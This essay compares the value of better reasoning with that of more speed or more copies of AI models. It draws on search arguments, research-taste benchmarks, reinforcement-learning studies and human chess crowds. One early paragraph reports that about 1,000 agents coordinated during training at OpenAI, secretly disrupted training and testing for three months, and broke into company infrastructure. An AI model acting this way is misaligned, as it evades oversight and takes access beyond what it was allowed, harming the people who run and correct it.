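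A different reply to Naam is that today's models have had little training in cooperation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that designers usually fix each agent's role in advance. It expects this to change, because the benefits of working in parallel grow as agents take on longer tasks. If so, the experiments have mostly tested agents that learned to work alone, and the results may not reliably predict how well later teams will perform.

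Some of the failures look like habits that training could change. Agents could learn to state their assumptions, or to keep a minority answer until someone has checked it. There are also signs that models can learn to cooperate without anyone intending it. According to Xu, Brown confirmed that about 1,000 agents had coordinated spontaneously during training at OpenAI. Over three months, without people knowing, they disrupted training and testing and finally broke into some of the company's infrastructure. Brown blamed the models' goals rather than the use of many agents, but the episode suggests that agents may already be better at working together than tests with fixed roles show.

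Training could also reduce the share of a team's budget that goes to communication. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might one day share their internal states directly instead of writing everything in words, which would leave more of the budget for reasoning. Training would not so easily remove the blind spots that copies share, and it cannot let a team divide a task whose steps must be done in order. A well-trained team asked for a diorite wall would leave the job to one agent, so it would do as well as a single agent but no better.

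## What does better reasoning buy that speed and numbers do not?

Better reasoning reduces the number of possibilities a mind has to try, while speed lets it try them sooner and a team can try several at once. On some long problems, better reasoning saves more time than any realistic increase in speed or number of copies could, but on others it saves very little.

### What better reasoning consists of

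Bostrom defines quality superintelligence without specifying what a better mind would do differently, but at least four abilities are specific enough to observe. The simplest is making good guesses about what to try. An experienced mechanic who hears a rattle might check two parts where a novice would check twenty.

Good concepts can also make a hard problem easy. Suppose someone removes two opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the other 62. A computer could settle the question by trying every arrangement, but that could take a very long time, and it would have to start again for a larger board. It is easier to notice that every domino covers one black square and one white one. The missing corners have the same colour, so the task is impossible, and the same argument works for square boards of any size.

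Holding more in mind at once helps when a problem depends on how its parts interact. If a program has 100 parts and a fault appears only when three particular parts interact, there are 161,700 sets of three that could be responsible. Someone who can think about only a few parts at a time must guess which sets to examine. A mind that could consider all 100 together might notice the conflict while reading the program.

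The last ability is judging unfinished work. An editor who can tell from two chapters that a novel will fail may save the author a year, and a chess player who can see that a position is lost does not need to examine the moves that follow.

### The search argument

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each step offers ten options, and only one of the 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences works. If a better mind can rule out eight wrong options at every step, it has 2<sup>20</sup> sequences left, or about a million.

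At one sequence per second, the better mind finishes within 12 days, while the weaker mind may need three trillion years. A million copies of the weaker mind, each running a thousand times as fast, would still need up to 3,200 years.

In general, let *b* be the number of options at each step, *k* the number the better mind has left, and *n* the number of steps. The weaker mind has *b<sup>n</sup>* sequences to try and the better one *k<sup>n</sup>*. If the weaker mind runs *s* times as fast and has *N* copies, they divide its total by *sN*, so to draw level it needs

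*sN* = (*b*/*k*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The right-hand side grows exponentially with the length of the problem. In the example, every extra step multiplies the speed or number of copies needed by five.

| Steps | Sequences with ten options per step | Sequences with two options per step | Speed-up or copies needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 32 | About 3,100 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 | About 10 million |
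| 20 | 10<sup>20</sup> | About 1 million | About 95 trillion |
| 40 | 10<sup>40</sup> | About 1 trillion | About 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The better mind also benefits from speed and numbers. At 40 steps, it would need up to 35,000 years on its own, but a million copies could finish in 13 days.

The example exaggerates the difference between most real minds, because it gives the weaker one no ability to guess. If the weaker mind could narrow each step to three options, it would need only about 3,300 times as much speed or as many copies to match the stronger one at 20 steps, which an organisation might be able to provide. At 100 steps it would need about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> times as much, so even a modest difference in judgement becomes decisive if the problem is long enough.

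The example also assumes that the better mind never discards the right option. If it kept the right option 95% of the time at each step, its million sequences would include the solution in only 36% of 20-step problems. In the rest, it would have to reconsider options it had rejected.

### When the argument fails

On short problems, having many copies of an AI is a good substitute for judgement. If a problem has three steps with ten options each, there are 1,000 possible sequences, and 1,000 copies can try them all at once.

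The advantage also shrinks when the searcher can check partial progress. If a lock has twenty ten-digit dials and each clicks at the right digit, a person with no idea of the code needs at most 200 tries, while someone who has narrowed each dial to two digits needs at most 40. That person is five times as fast however many dials there are, and five people without the same knowledge could match them by dividing up the dials. If the lock clicked only when a whole group of five dials was correct, the totals would be 400,000 and 128, so narrowing the options helps more when feedback is less frequent.

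A useful check has to show that a step leads towards the solution. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid steps, but a valid step may not bring the solution any closer. Mathematicians therefore still need judgement to choose among valid steps.

Some problems have so many solutions that enough copies guessing at random will probably find one. Other problems provide no clues to reason from. If someone has chosen a 20-digit code at random, better reasoning doesn't make a guess more likely to be right, though it might suggest another way to get the code, such as looking for where the owner wrote it down.

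### Differences among people

Congenital amusia, Bostrom's example of a missing faculty, fits the search argument quite well. A person who cannot recognise tunes could still identify one, slowly, by measuring the pitch of each note and comparing the results with printed music. Writing a good tune would be much harder, because a composer can reject most continuations by ear at once, whereas someone with amusia might have to finish many tunes and ask other people to judge each one. But amusia only shows what happens when a few people lack an ability that others have, not that there are equally useful abilities that everyone lacks.

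In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, so for every hundred who publish one, about one publishes ten. William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, suggested in 1957 that a researcher's output depends on the product of their abilities at several tasks, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it, recognising a worthwhile result and writing it up. On this account, someone 50% better at each of eight tasks would produce about 25 times as much, because small advantages multiply over many steps, as in the search argument.

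Papers are a poor measure of quality, and fame may be no better. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* argues that researchers in a field have limited attention and tend to cite what others have already cited. According to this reader, a model of citation with no term for merit explains nearly all of the skewed distribution of citations. The reader adds that James Watson and Francis Crick became famous as geniuses for finding the structure of DNA, though rivals would have found it within months. Both did impressive work later, but by then they had the funding and freedom that come with fame.

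Timing matters too. Another reader, who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, says the experiments that won its discoverers a Nobel Prize were fairly simple apart from the original insight. Later experiments were far more difficult but earned much less recognition.

Some of what looks like genius is accumulated culture. It took Newton and Leibniz to invent calculus, but students now use it to solve problems that defeated earlier mathematicians. Rivals who learn a better mind's concepts can use them too, so that mind may have to keep them secret to stay ahead. But inherited knowledge cannot explain why researchers with the same training differ in what they achieve. Luck or funding might explain it, but historians cannot rerun a career to find out. AI developers can come much closer by giving several copies of each of two models the same problem and budget, then comparing the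 results.

### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It matters most when experiments are scarce. Suppose one idea in a hundred is good and a laboratory can test only 20 ideas. If it picks at random from 1,000 ideas, it can expect to test 0.2 good ones. Ten times as many copies of an AI might produce 10,000 ideas, but the expected number of good ones tested would still be 0.2. If better taste raised the share of good ideas among those tested to one in ten, the laboratory could expect to test two.

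This shortage motivated *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which trained small models to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark. *rTaste* (2026) adds that an agent can run every experiment correctly and still waste its budget on experiments with predictable outcomes. In information theory, a yes-or-no experiment with even odds yields one bit of information. If the researcher is justifiably 99% sure of the result, the experiment yields an average of 0.08 bits, so a dozen such experiments teach about as much as one with even odds.

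Forecasters treat research taste as a separate input to AI progress. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided AI research into choosing experiments, which requires taste, and carrying them out. They guessed that an AI that matched the best human coders would speed up research about fivefold, one that also matched the best researchers 25-fold, and one far better than any researcher 250-fold. All three AIs would have the same advantages in speed and numbers, 30 times those of the company's staff, so the differences come from their abilities. But the forecast relies heavily on intuition, so it is better evidence of the forecasters' beliefs than of the value of taste.

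*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured taste more directly by giving 20 models and 24 human experts a set of eight AI research problems. Each participant chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote everyone's code and ran it on a single chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. A model had a multiplier of 2 if it needed 20 hours to match a score that took the best expert 40.

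Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each model made six attempts per problem, which reduces the role of luck. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that a multiplier of 2 is equivalent to twice as much time on the same hardware, not twice as much hardware. More time allows more rounds of learning from results, while more hardware only allows more experiments in each round.

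A multiplier of 2.3 is tiny compared with the numbers in the search argument, but these problems gave the researcher a score after every experiment. That makes them more like the lock that clicks when each dial is set correctly, where better judgement saves a fixed proportion of the work. The result may be weak evidence about problems where nobody knows for years whether a research direction was right.

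Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested choices made without such feedback. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the sources and ideas in the proposals with those in papers that people published in 2026. Human papers resembled one another only slightly on this measure, and the AI proposals' resemblance to human papers on ideas was 18% of that level. Agents often chose the same problems as people but seldom the same concrete approaches. Scores for populations up to 17 times larger levelled off well below the human score.

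An unusual proposal could still be a good one, so Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers most on expected chance of success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst. This supports the view that numbers do not replace taste, but several of the models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were cheap ones rather than their makers' best, and people writing in 2026 could read work from that year that the agents could not.

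Human research taste is hard to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time at first, and 68% of the time when they had discussed their disagreements and felt strongly confident. On 92 pairs selected for clear differences, people agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard because the experts could share a mistake, but nobody had run the proposed studies to see which would succeed.

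### Is there one thing called quality?

James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* separates meanings of intelligence that lead to different predictions about AI. If intelligence is a single quantity, Fodor thinks it could plausibly rise quickly, because each gain might help produce the next, but this rise is highly unlikely to bring mastery of hacking, persuasion, strategy and every other useful skill. If intelligence is the whole collection of human skills, a superintelligence would have that mastery by definition, but there is no single quantity to increase and a rapid rise is highly unlikely.

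Tests of taste give him some support. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed close to chance when judging safety proposals, though both were among the best models at general work with tools. A model can evidently be good at carrying out research without being good at judging it.

A commenter on Fodor's essay replied that a few underlying abilities might account for most human reasoning, and that an AI could improve several of them at once. The commenter cited the writer Tim Ferriss, who credits his success in many fields to a few general rules for learning. A second commenter suspected survivorship bias, since many people may follow similar rules and fail unnoticed. Genewein and colleagues accept that intelligence can in theory be measured on a single scale, the Legg-Hutter score, but expect real systems to have uneven abilities.

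The search argument requires only that one mind choose better than another on the problem at hand, so it doesn't need a single scale. But Fodor's objection does weaken any inference from ability in one field to ability in another. A model that finds proofs no mathematician could find may be no better than an ordinary diplomat at judging what a foreign government will accept.

### Do the returns diminish?

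The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond, which gets harder once the easiest fish are caught. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

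Thorstad also criticises an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who noted that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person enabled Alan Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example, from a time when easy discoveries in computing were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design computers.

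Harder problems slow down every kind of mind, so the fishing argument does not favour speed or numbers over quality. If the remaining discoveries take longer chains of reasoning, the search argument suggests that quality will matter more. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If the survey is right, a mind that achieved the same gain by reasoning better would save an exponential amount of computing. This makes a much better mind more valuable, though it also makes it less likely that more computers alone will produce one.

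On some problems, better reasoning stops helping once a mind can pick the right option at every step. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one is more intelligent than the other.

Thorstad's main target is sustained growth, and on that question the forecasters disagree with him only about the numbers. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes the possibility of a "taste-only singularity", in which AIs improve faster and faster because their research taste keeps improving, even with no more computers. In the model, taste multiplies the value of each experiment, while progress makes further ideas harder to find. If *S* is the efficiency of AI software, and the supply of experiments stays fixed,

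growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*<sup>*m* − *β*</sup>

where *m* measures how fast taste improves as software does, and *β* how fast ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if *m* is larger than *β* and slows down if it is smaller.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate of improving taste into the model, its probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that progress on eight problems with quick feedback carries over to AI research in general.

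A single improvement in reasoning may matter even if further growth slows. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. In the 20-step example, a mind that narrowed each step to two options instead of three would already match 3,300 copies of its rival.

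## How much extra speed or how many copies make up for weaker reasoning?

The exchange rate between a weaker and a stronger AI model is the amount of extra thinking time, or the number of extra copies, that the weaker one needs to do equally well on a given task. It is easiest to calculate when someone can recognise every right answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* for the weaker model and *q* for the stronger one, the weaker model matches a single attempt by the stronger with

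*k* = log(1 − *q*) / log(1 − *p*)

attempts. When *q* is 50%, *k* is about 7 if *p* is 10%, 69 if *p* is 1%, and 6,900 if *p* is 1 in 10,000. A fast computer can make these attempts one after another and a group of copies can make them all at once, so *k* applies to both. The two rates differ if the model uses extra time for something other than fresh attempts, such as improving an earlier answer.

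### Training time against playing time

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives an early measurement from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes by having them play against themselves, then varied how many positions they searched before each move on the largest board, from one to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a network play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. At that rate, searching 512 positions instead of one was worth about 200 times as much training compute. The trade-off has limits, since a network must search at least one position and cannot play better than perfectly.

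Jones had expected a unit of compute to help much more during play than during training. One likely reason it didn't is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. But the owner pays for training once and for search at every move, so training is the better investment if the network will play often enough.

Jones found that a Hex-playing network with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers, with twice as many draws for twice the compute, and the highest number won. If Hex worked like that, playing better would amount to having more strategies to choose from. Jones treats this similarity as a coincidence unless it appears in other games.

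Extra training compute seems to save less inference compute in language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that developers need 10 to 100 times as much training compute to cut inference compute by a factor of ten.

### Small language models with many attempts

When Brown and colleagues gave a model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software faults, it fixed 56% of them, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. They also plotted coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. For models of the same family, the curves had similar slopes but started at different points, so a smaller model needed roughly a fixed multiple of a larger one's attempts to reach any given coverage.

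The number of attempts a smaller model needed to match one attempt by a larger model depended on the task. With equal compute, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights solved more problems in at least one attempt than one with 70 billion on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model almost always solved more in competitive programming. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, one attempt by the larger model used as much compute as 7.8 attempts by the smaller on one of the mathematics sets and 10.7 on the programming problems. The smaller model therefore needed fewer than about eight attempts to match each attempt by the larger on that mathematics set, and usually more than about eleven on the programming problems.

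Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a small model that used extra inference compute with a model about 14 times as large that answered once. They gave both the same total budget for training and use. If the larger model has *M* times as many weights, and people generate *R* tokens in use for every token of training text, the smaller model can spend

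*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

times its normal compute on each question. With *M* = 14, this is about 258 times when *R* is 0.16, but only 16 times when *R* is 22, because the savings on training then have to cover many more questions.

The small model usually did better on easy and medium questions from high-school mathematics competitions, especially when *R* was low. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute helped very little and the larger model usually won. This is partly because Snell and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the small model solved each question in 2,048 attempts, so the hardest questions were those on which its *p* was lowest.

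They also compared speed with copies by letting the model either revise one answer repeatedly or make separate attempts. On easy questions, the model did best when it used its whole budget for revisions, which have to happen in order. On hard questions, a mixture of the two worked best, probably because revising an answer helps little if it starts with the wrong approach.

Developers can plan for the trade-off between stronger reasoning and more attempts when they choose a model's size. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), a model half the size gets twice as many attempts for the same inference compute. This favours smaller models trained on more than the usual 20 tokens of text per weight.

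### Does training add ability or only reliability?

Developers first train a base model to predict text. To improve its reasoning, they then let it attempt problems with checkable answers and adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

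The trained versions did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate for single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's written reasoning, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

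Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how reinforcement learning could make a model lose abilities. A common method compares about eight attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of these groups contain no success to reinforce. Training on easier problems also makes the model's answers less varied, so its rare correct answers to hard problems may disappear. Zhou got better results than ordinary training, both with one attempt and with many, by keeping the model close to its base version on problems where all eight attempts had failed.

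One objection to Yue and colleagues is that a base model can reach a right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a correct answer only if another model also judged the reasoning correct. By that standard, a trained model with 32 billion weights beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

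But Yue and colleagues had read some of the reasoning and found at least one sound attempt on 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that their base model solved. They also found that base models had the same lead in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Luck may therefore explain some of the lead in mathematics, but probably not the whole pattern.

The result also varies with the model and the task. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a base model with 7 billion weights caught up with its reinforcement-trained version on the AIME at 64 attempts, but a 32-billion-weight base model never did. Both sizes gained coverage from training on a kind of logic puzzle that was probably rarer in their original training text.

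The clearest case of a model gaining a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented puzzles in a new programming language and tested a model with 4 billion weights on 100 puzzles of one type, with 128 attempts at each. All 12,800 attempts failed, so the model's average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and switched to rewarding only complete solutions once the model had made some progress. For about 450 more training steps it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then it suddenly found the method and went on to solve all of them.

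*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain for an agent that searches documents. On 100 questions whose second search depended on the result of the first, the trained agent solved five that the base agent had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the base agent had solved. This is weak evidence, since six tosses of a fair coin split five to one or more unevenly 22% of the time. On mathematics without tools, the trained agent gained three problems and lost three.

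The controlled study *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning added ability only when the base model had room to improve and the training problems were just within its reach. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar view as the current consensus.

Whether training gives a model new ability or only makes it more reliable depends partly on how many attempts it saves. As Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing would eventually write every solution, so with unlimited attempts no training could add ability. Training that saves ten attempts makes a model more reliable, but if it saves a billion, the model has in practice learned something new. Training reduced the number of attempts Sun and colleagues'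 model needed by a factor of at least thousands, whereas a few hundred attempts at most could match most of the gains that Yue and colleagues measured. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

If Yue and colleagues' pattern holds for larger models, reinforcement learning also makes extra copies less useful. The trained model finds most of the solutions it can reach in its first few attempts, while its base version keeps finding new ones. Using the base version's advantage requires a good verifier and enough hardware for hundreds of attempts.

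### Problems the weaker model never solves

The exchange rate grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, and a model's average score can hide how many problems have a *p* near zero. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights succeeded in 27% of single attempts at 128 mathematics problems, but almost never solved 44 of them.

When many problems have success rates near zero, the share still unsolved after *N* attempts falls roughly as *N*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where a smaller *α* means more very hard problems. If *α* is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts. A model that leaves 40% of the problems unsolved would then need a thousand times as many attempts to match one that leaves 5%. If the weaker model has no chance of solving more than 5% of the problems, no number of attempts will be enough.

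Adding copies of a different weak model helps less when both models tend to fail on the same problems. Gemma-7B, from another company, had trouble with mostly the same problems, and on 38 of the 128, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6. Strong systems also share some failures. In a standard test of 500 real software faults, all 175 submitted systems failed to fix the same 26.

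### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

An imperfect verifier limits how accurate the weaker model can become. As before, *f* is the chance that an attempt is wrong but passes the check, and right answers always pass. If someone makes *N* attempts and picks at random among those that pass, the chance of ending up with a right answer is

*p*/(*p* + *f*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>]

When *p* is 5% and *f* is 2%, the weaker model can never be right more than 71% of the time. It needs 17 attempts to match a model that is right half the time and 54 to match one that is right 70% of the time. No number of attempts is enough to match one that is right 75% of the time.

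Stroebl and colleagues found that some models' programs were faulty so often, even after passing the basic tests, that no number of attempts could match a single attempt by GPT-4o. If a faulty program does more harm than a good one is worth, it can be best not to use a weak model at all.

A later paper, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, can be reconciled with these earlier results, although it found that a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch. Of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% passed basic tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. But a strong model also makes fewer mistakes. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then at those pass rates, 88% of the weak model's passing programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong one's.

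Checking each answer several times doesn't always help. Of more than 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference on these problems, but it raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points on difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

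### Long tasks

A small difference in reliability matters more on longer tasks if one mistake is enough to ruin the task. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of this for AI agents, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, in which the agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. The agent's success rate then has a half-life of *h* hours, and it completes a task that would take a person *t* hours with probability 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>.

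Suppose the weaker model has a half-life of one hour and the stronger one four hours.

| Length of task | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds | Attempts the weaker model needs to match one by the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 84% | About 3 |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | 50% | About 11 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 25% | About 74 |
| 16 hours | 1 in 65,536 | 6.3% | About 4,200 |
| 40 hours | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 1,024 | About 1.1 billion |

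Three copies can make up for the difference on an hour's work, but no realistic number can do so on a week's. The number needed grows exponentially, as it did in the search argument for problems with many choices. Here mistakes cause the growth, so the number can become impractically large even on routine work that both models understand. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better than Ord's model predicts.

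Extra copies also cannot make up for too few steps when each step depends on the one before. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, an agent must find the name of a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality. An agent limited to one search per attempt cannot do both, no matter how many attempts it makes.

### The cost of an easy task and a hard one

Ordinary software faults are fairly easy for both weak and strong models to fix. Brown and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the weaker model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 300 faults. At 2024 prices, each attempt cost $0.0072 with DeepSeek and $0.17 with Claude. DeepSeek fixed 29.6% of the faults with five attempts at each, for a total of $10.80, or $0.12 per fixed fault. Claude fixed 26.7% with one attempt at each, for a total of $51, or $0.64 per fixed fault.

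The hard task is a 16-hour job, attempted by two models with the half-lives in the table. Suppose an hour of the job costs as much as one attempt at a software fault, and the work is checked only at the end. An attempt by the weaker model costs about $0.12, and it needs 65,536 attempts on average. An attempt by the stronger model costs $2.72, and it needs 16. If each model made its attempts one after another, the weaker one would have to run about 4,000 times as fast as the stronger one to finish in the same time.

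| Task | Weaker model's cost per success | Stronger model's cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software fault | $0.12 | $0.64 |
| 16-hour job, checked at the end | About $7,550 | About $44 |
| 16-hour job, checked every hour | About $0.23 | About $3.23 |

If a reliable check follows each hour of work, as in the last row, a model has to repeat only the hour that went wrong. The weaker model then needs an average of two attempts at each hour of work and is cheaper again. Without these checks, the stronger model is cheaper for any job longer than about six hours.

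The prices are out of date. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. If both models' prices fall at the same rate, the six-hour threshold doesn't change.

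## Can organised humanity match a single stronger mind?

Nobody could design an airliner alone, but firms, markets and universities let ordinary people do such things together. Humanity is already a powerful collective, so it might match a mind stronger than any of its members. Chess provides a small test, because champions have several times played against crowds.

### Kasparov versus the World

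In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, began an internet game, run by Microsoft, against anyone who wanted to take part. Each side had about a day per move, and the World played whichever move received the most votes. Four strong players aged 14 to 19 acted as coaches, each recommending a move. Using young players was apparently Kasparov's idea (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*). About 50,000 people voted during the game, and about 5,000 on a typical move. Many were beginners, and on one move 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

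*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that 90% to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest met on an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts. One coach, 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked closely with them. Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* describes how she gathered the best ideas into a public tree of moves and replies, so that people did not waste time on lines someone had already refuted. The World played every move she recommended from move 10 to move 50. Nielsen contrasts this with an earlier game in which the former champion Anatoly Karpov crushed a much less coordinated World team.

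Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Computer databases covering every position with seven pieces now show that the World could have drawn until its 54th move. On that move Krush recommended giving up a pawn, the voters agreed, and the position was lost. The other three coaches had recommended moves that would have drawn. The crowd had found correct moves but could not recognise them. Sampling many answers from a language model has the same problem when there is no verifier to pick out the correct ones.

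The team had other problems too. On moves 51 and 52 the voters narrowly rejected the analysts' choices, which made the draw harder to find. Some people claimed to have rigged the vote on move 51. Microsoft denied that this was possible, but one member then cast 5% of a later vote alone to prove that it was. On move 58 Krush's recommendation arrived late, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. The World was already losing by then, but perhaps not hopelessly. After the mistake on move 54, Kasparov could still have needed 83 moves to force a win, and Marko and Haworth report that his first analysis after the game did not find a forced win.

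Kasparov also had help from other strong players and from chess programs, and he read the team's public discussions.

A single game is weak evidence about which side was stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each loses a quarter of them, so the World could have been Kasparov's equal and still lost. The quality of the World's play is better evidence. A chess player commenting on Nielsen's essay put Kasparov 300 to 400 rating points above Krush and about 150 above Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who sent her ideas. Those gaps predict that Kasparov would score 85% to 91% against Krush and 70% against Khalifman, yet the World kept a drawable position for 53 moves.

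The commenter was not surprised, because weaker players with a day per move can consult books and try out moves on a board, which narrows the gap. The commenter also thought the thousands of voters hardly mattered, because they were mostly following Krush and a few grandmasters. Nielsen replied that a large number of people had made small contributions, and that Krush had channelled them. Under either account, the group played perhaps 150 points better than its strongest members would have alone, which was enough to trouble Kasparov. Against an opponent 1,000 points above the group's best member, the same gain would leave the group with an expected score below 1%.

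A larger crowd did better in 2025 against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. About 143,000 people took part over six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). The starting position was random, so memorised openings were of little use. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, reports that the World forced a draw after 32 moves with the help of five coaches. It had nearly lost on move five, when 35% of voters chose a move that would have given away a piece. That move finished only 700 votes behind the most popular one. Carlsen thought he had been slightly better early on, but said the World never gave him a chance afterwards. The result would mean less if many voters had secretly consulted chess programs, which by then were far stronger than Carlsen.

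### Are corporations already superintelligences?

Some people argue that corporations are already superintelligences. Robert Miles sets out the argument in *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation*. A corporation can reason about the world, pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and outperform individuals at many mental tasks. SpaceX, for instance, designs better rockets than any one engineer could. Some conclude that corporations need much tighter control, while others say there is little to fear from superintelligence if corporations are examples of it. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* strengthens the argument by counting an organisation's computers as part of it, since it can improve them much faster than it can improve its staff.

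Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that corporations are superhuman only at work many people can do in parallel. He accepts that Boeing designs far better airliners than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. Companies are often worse at strategy than their cleverest employee, and sometimes their share price falls as soon as they announce a decision because outsiders can see that it is a bad one.

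He also cites Kasparov's victory over the World, which supports him less than he suggests. The World played above the level of its members, though not far above it.

Miles uses a simple model to show why the gain from adding people might be small. Suppose the quality of one person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a group always picks its best idea. The best of 100 ideas would average about 150, the best of 1,000 about 165, and the best of seven billion about 228. Miles's own simulation gave about 125 for 100 people and 135 for 1,000, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10. A mind whose typical ideas scored 250 would usually beat the best idea of everyone on Earth.

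As Miles points out, even this overstates what real groups can do, because people tend to have similar ideas and may not know which is best. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake but that proved nearly decisive. If an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested that move, the managers would almost certainly have rejected it.

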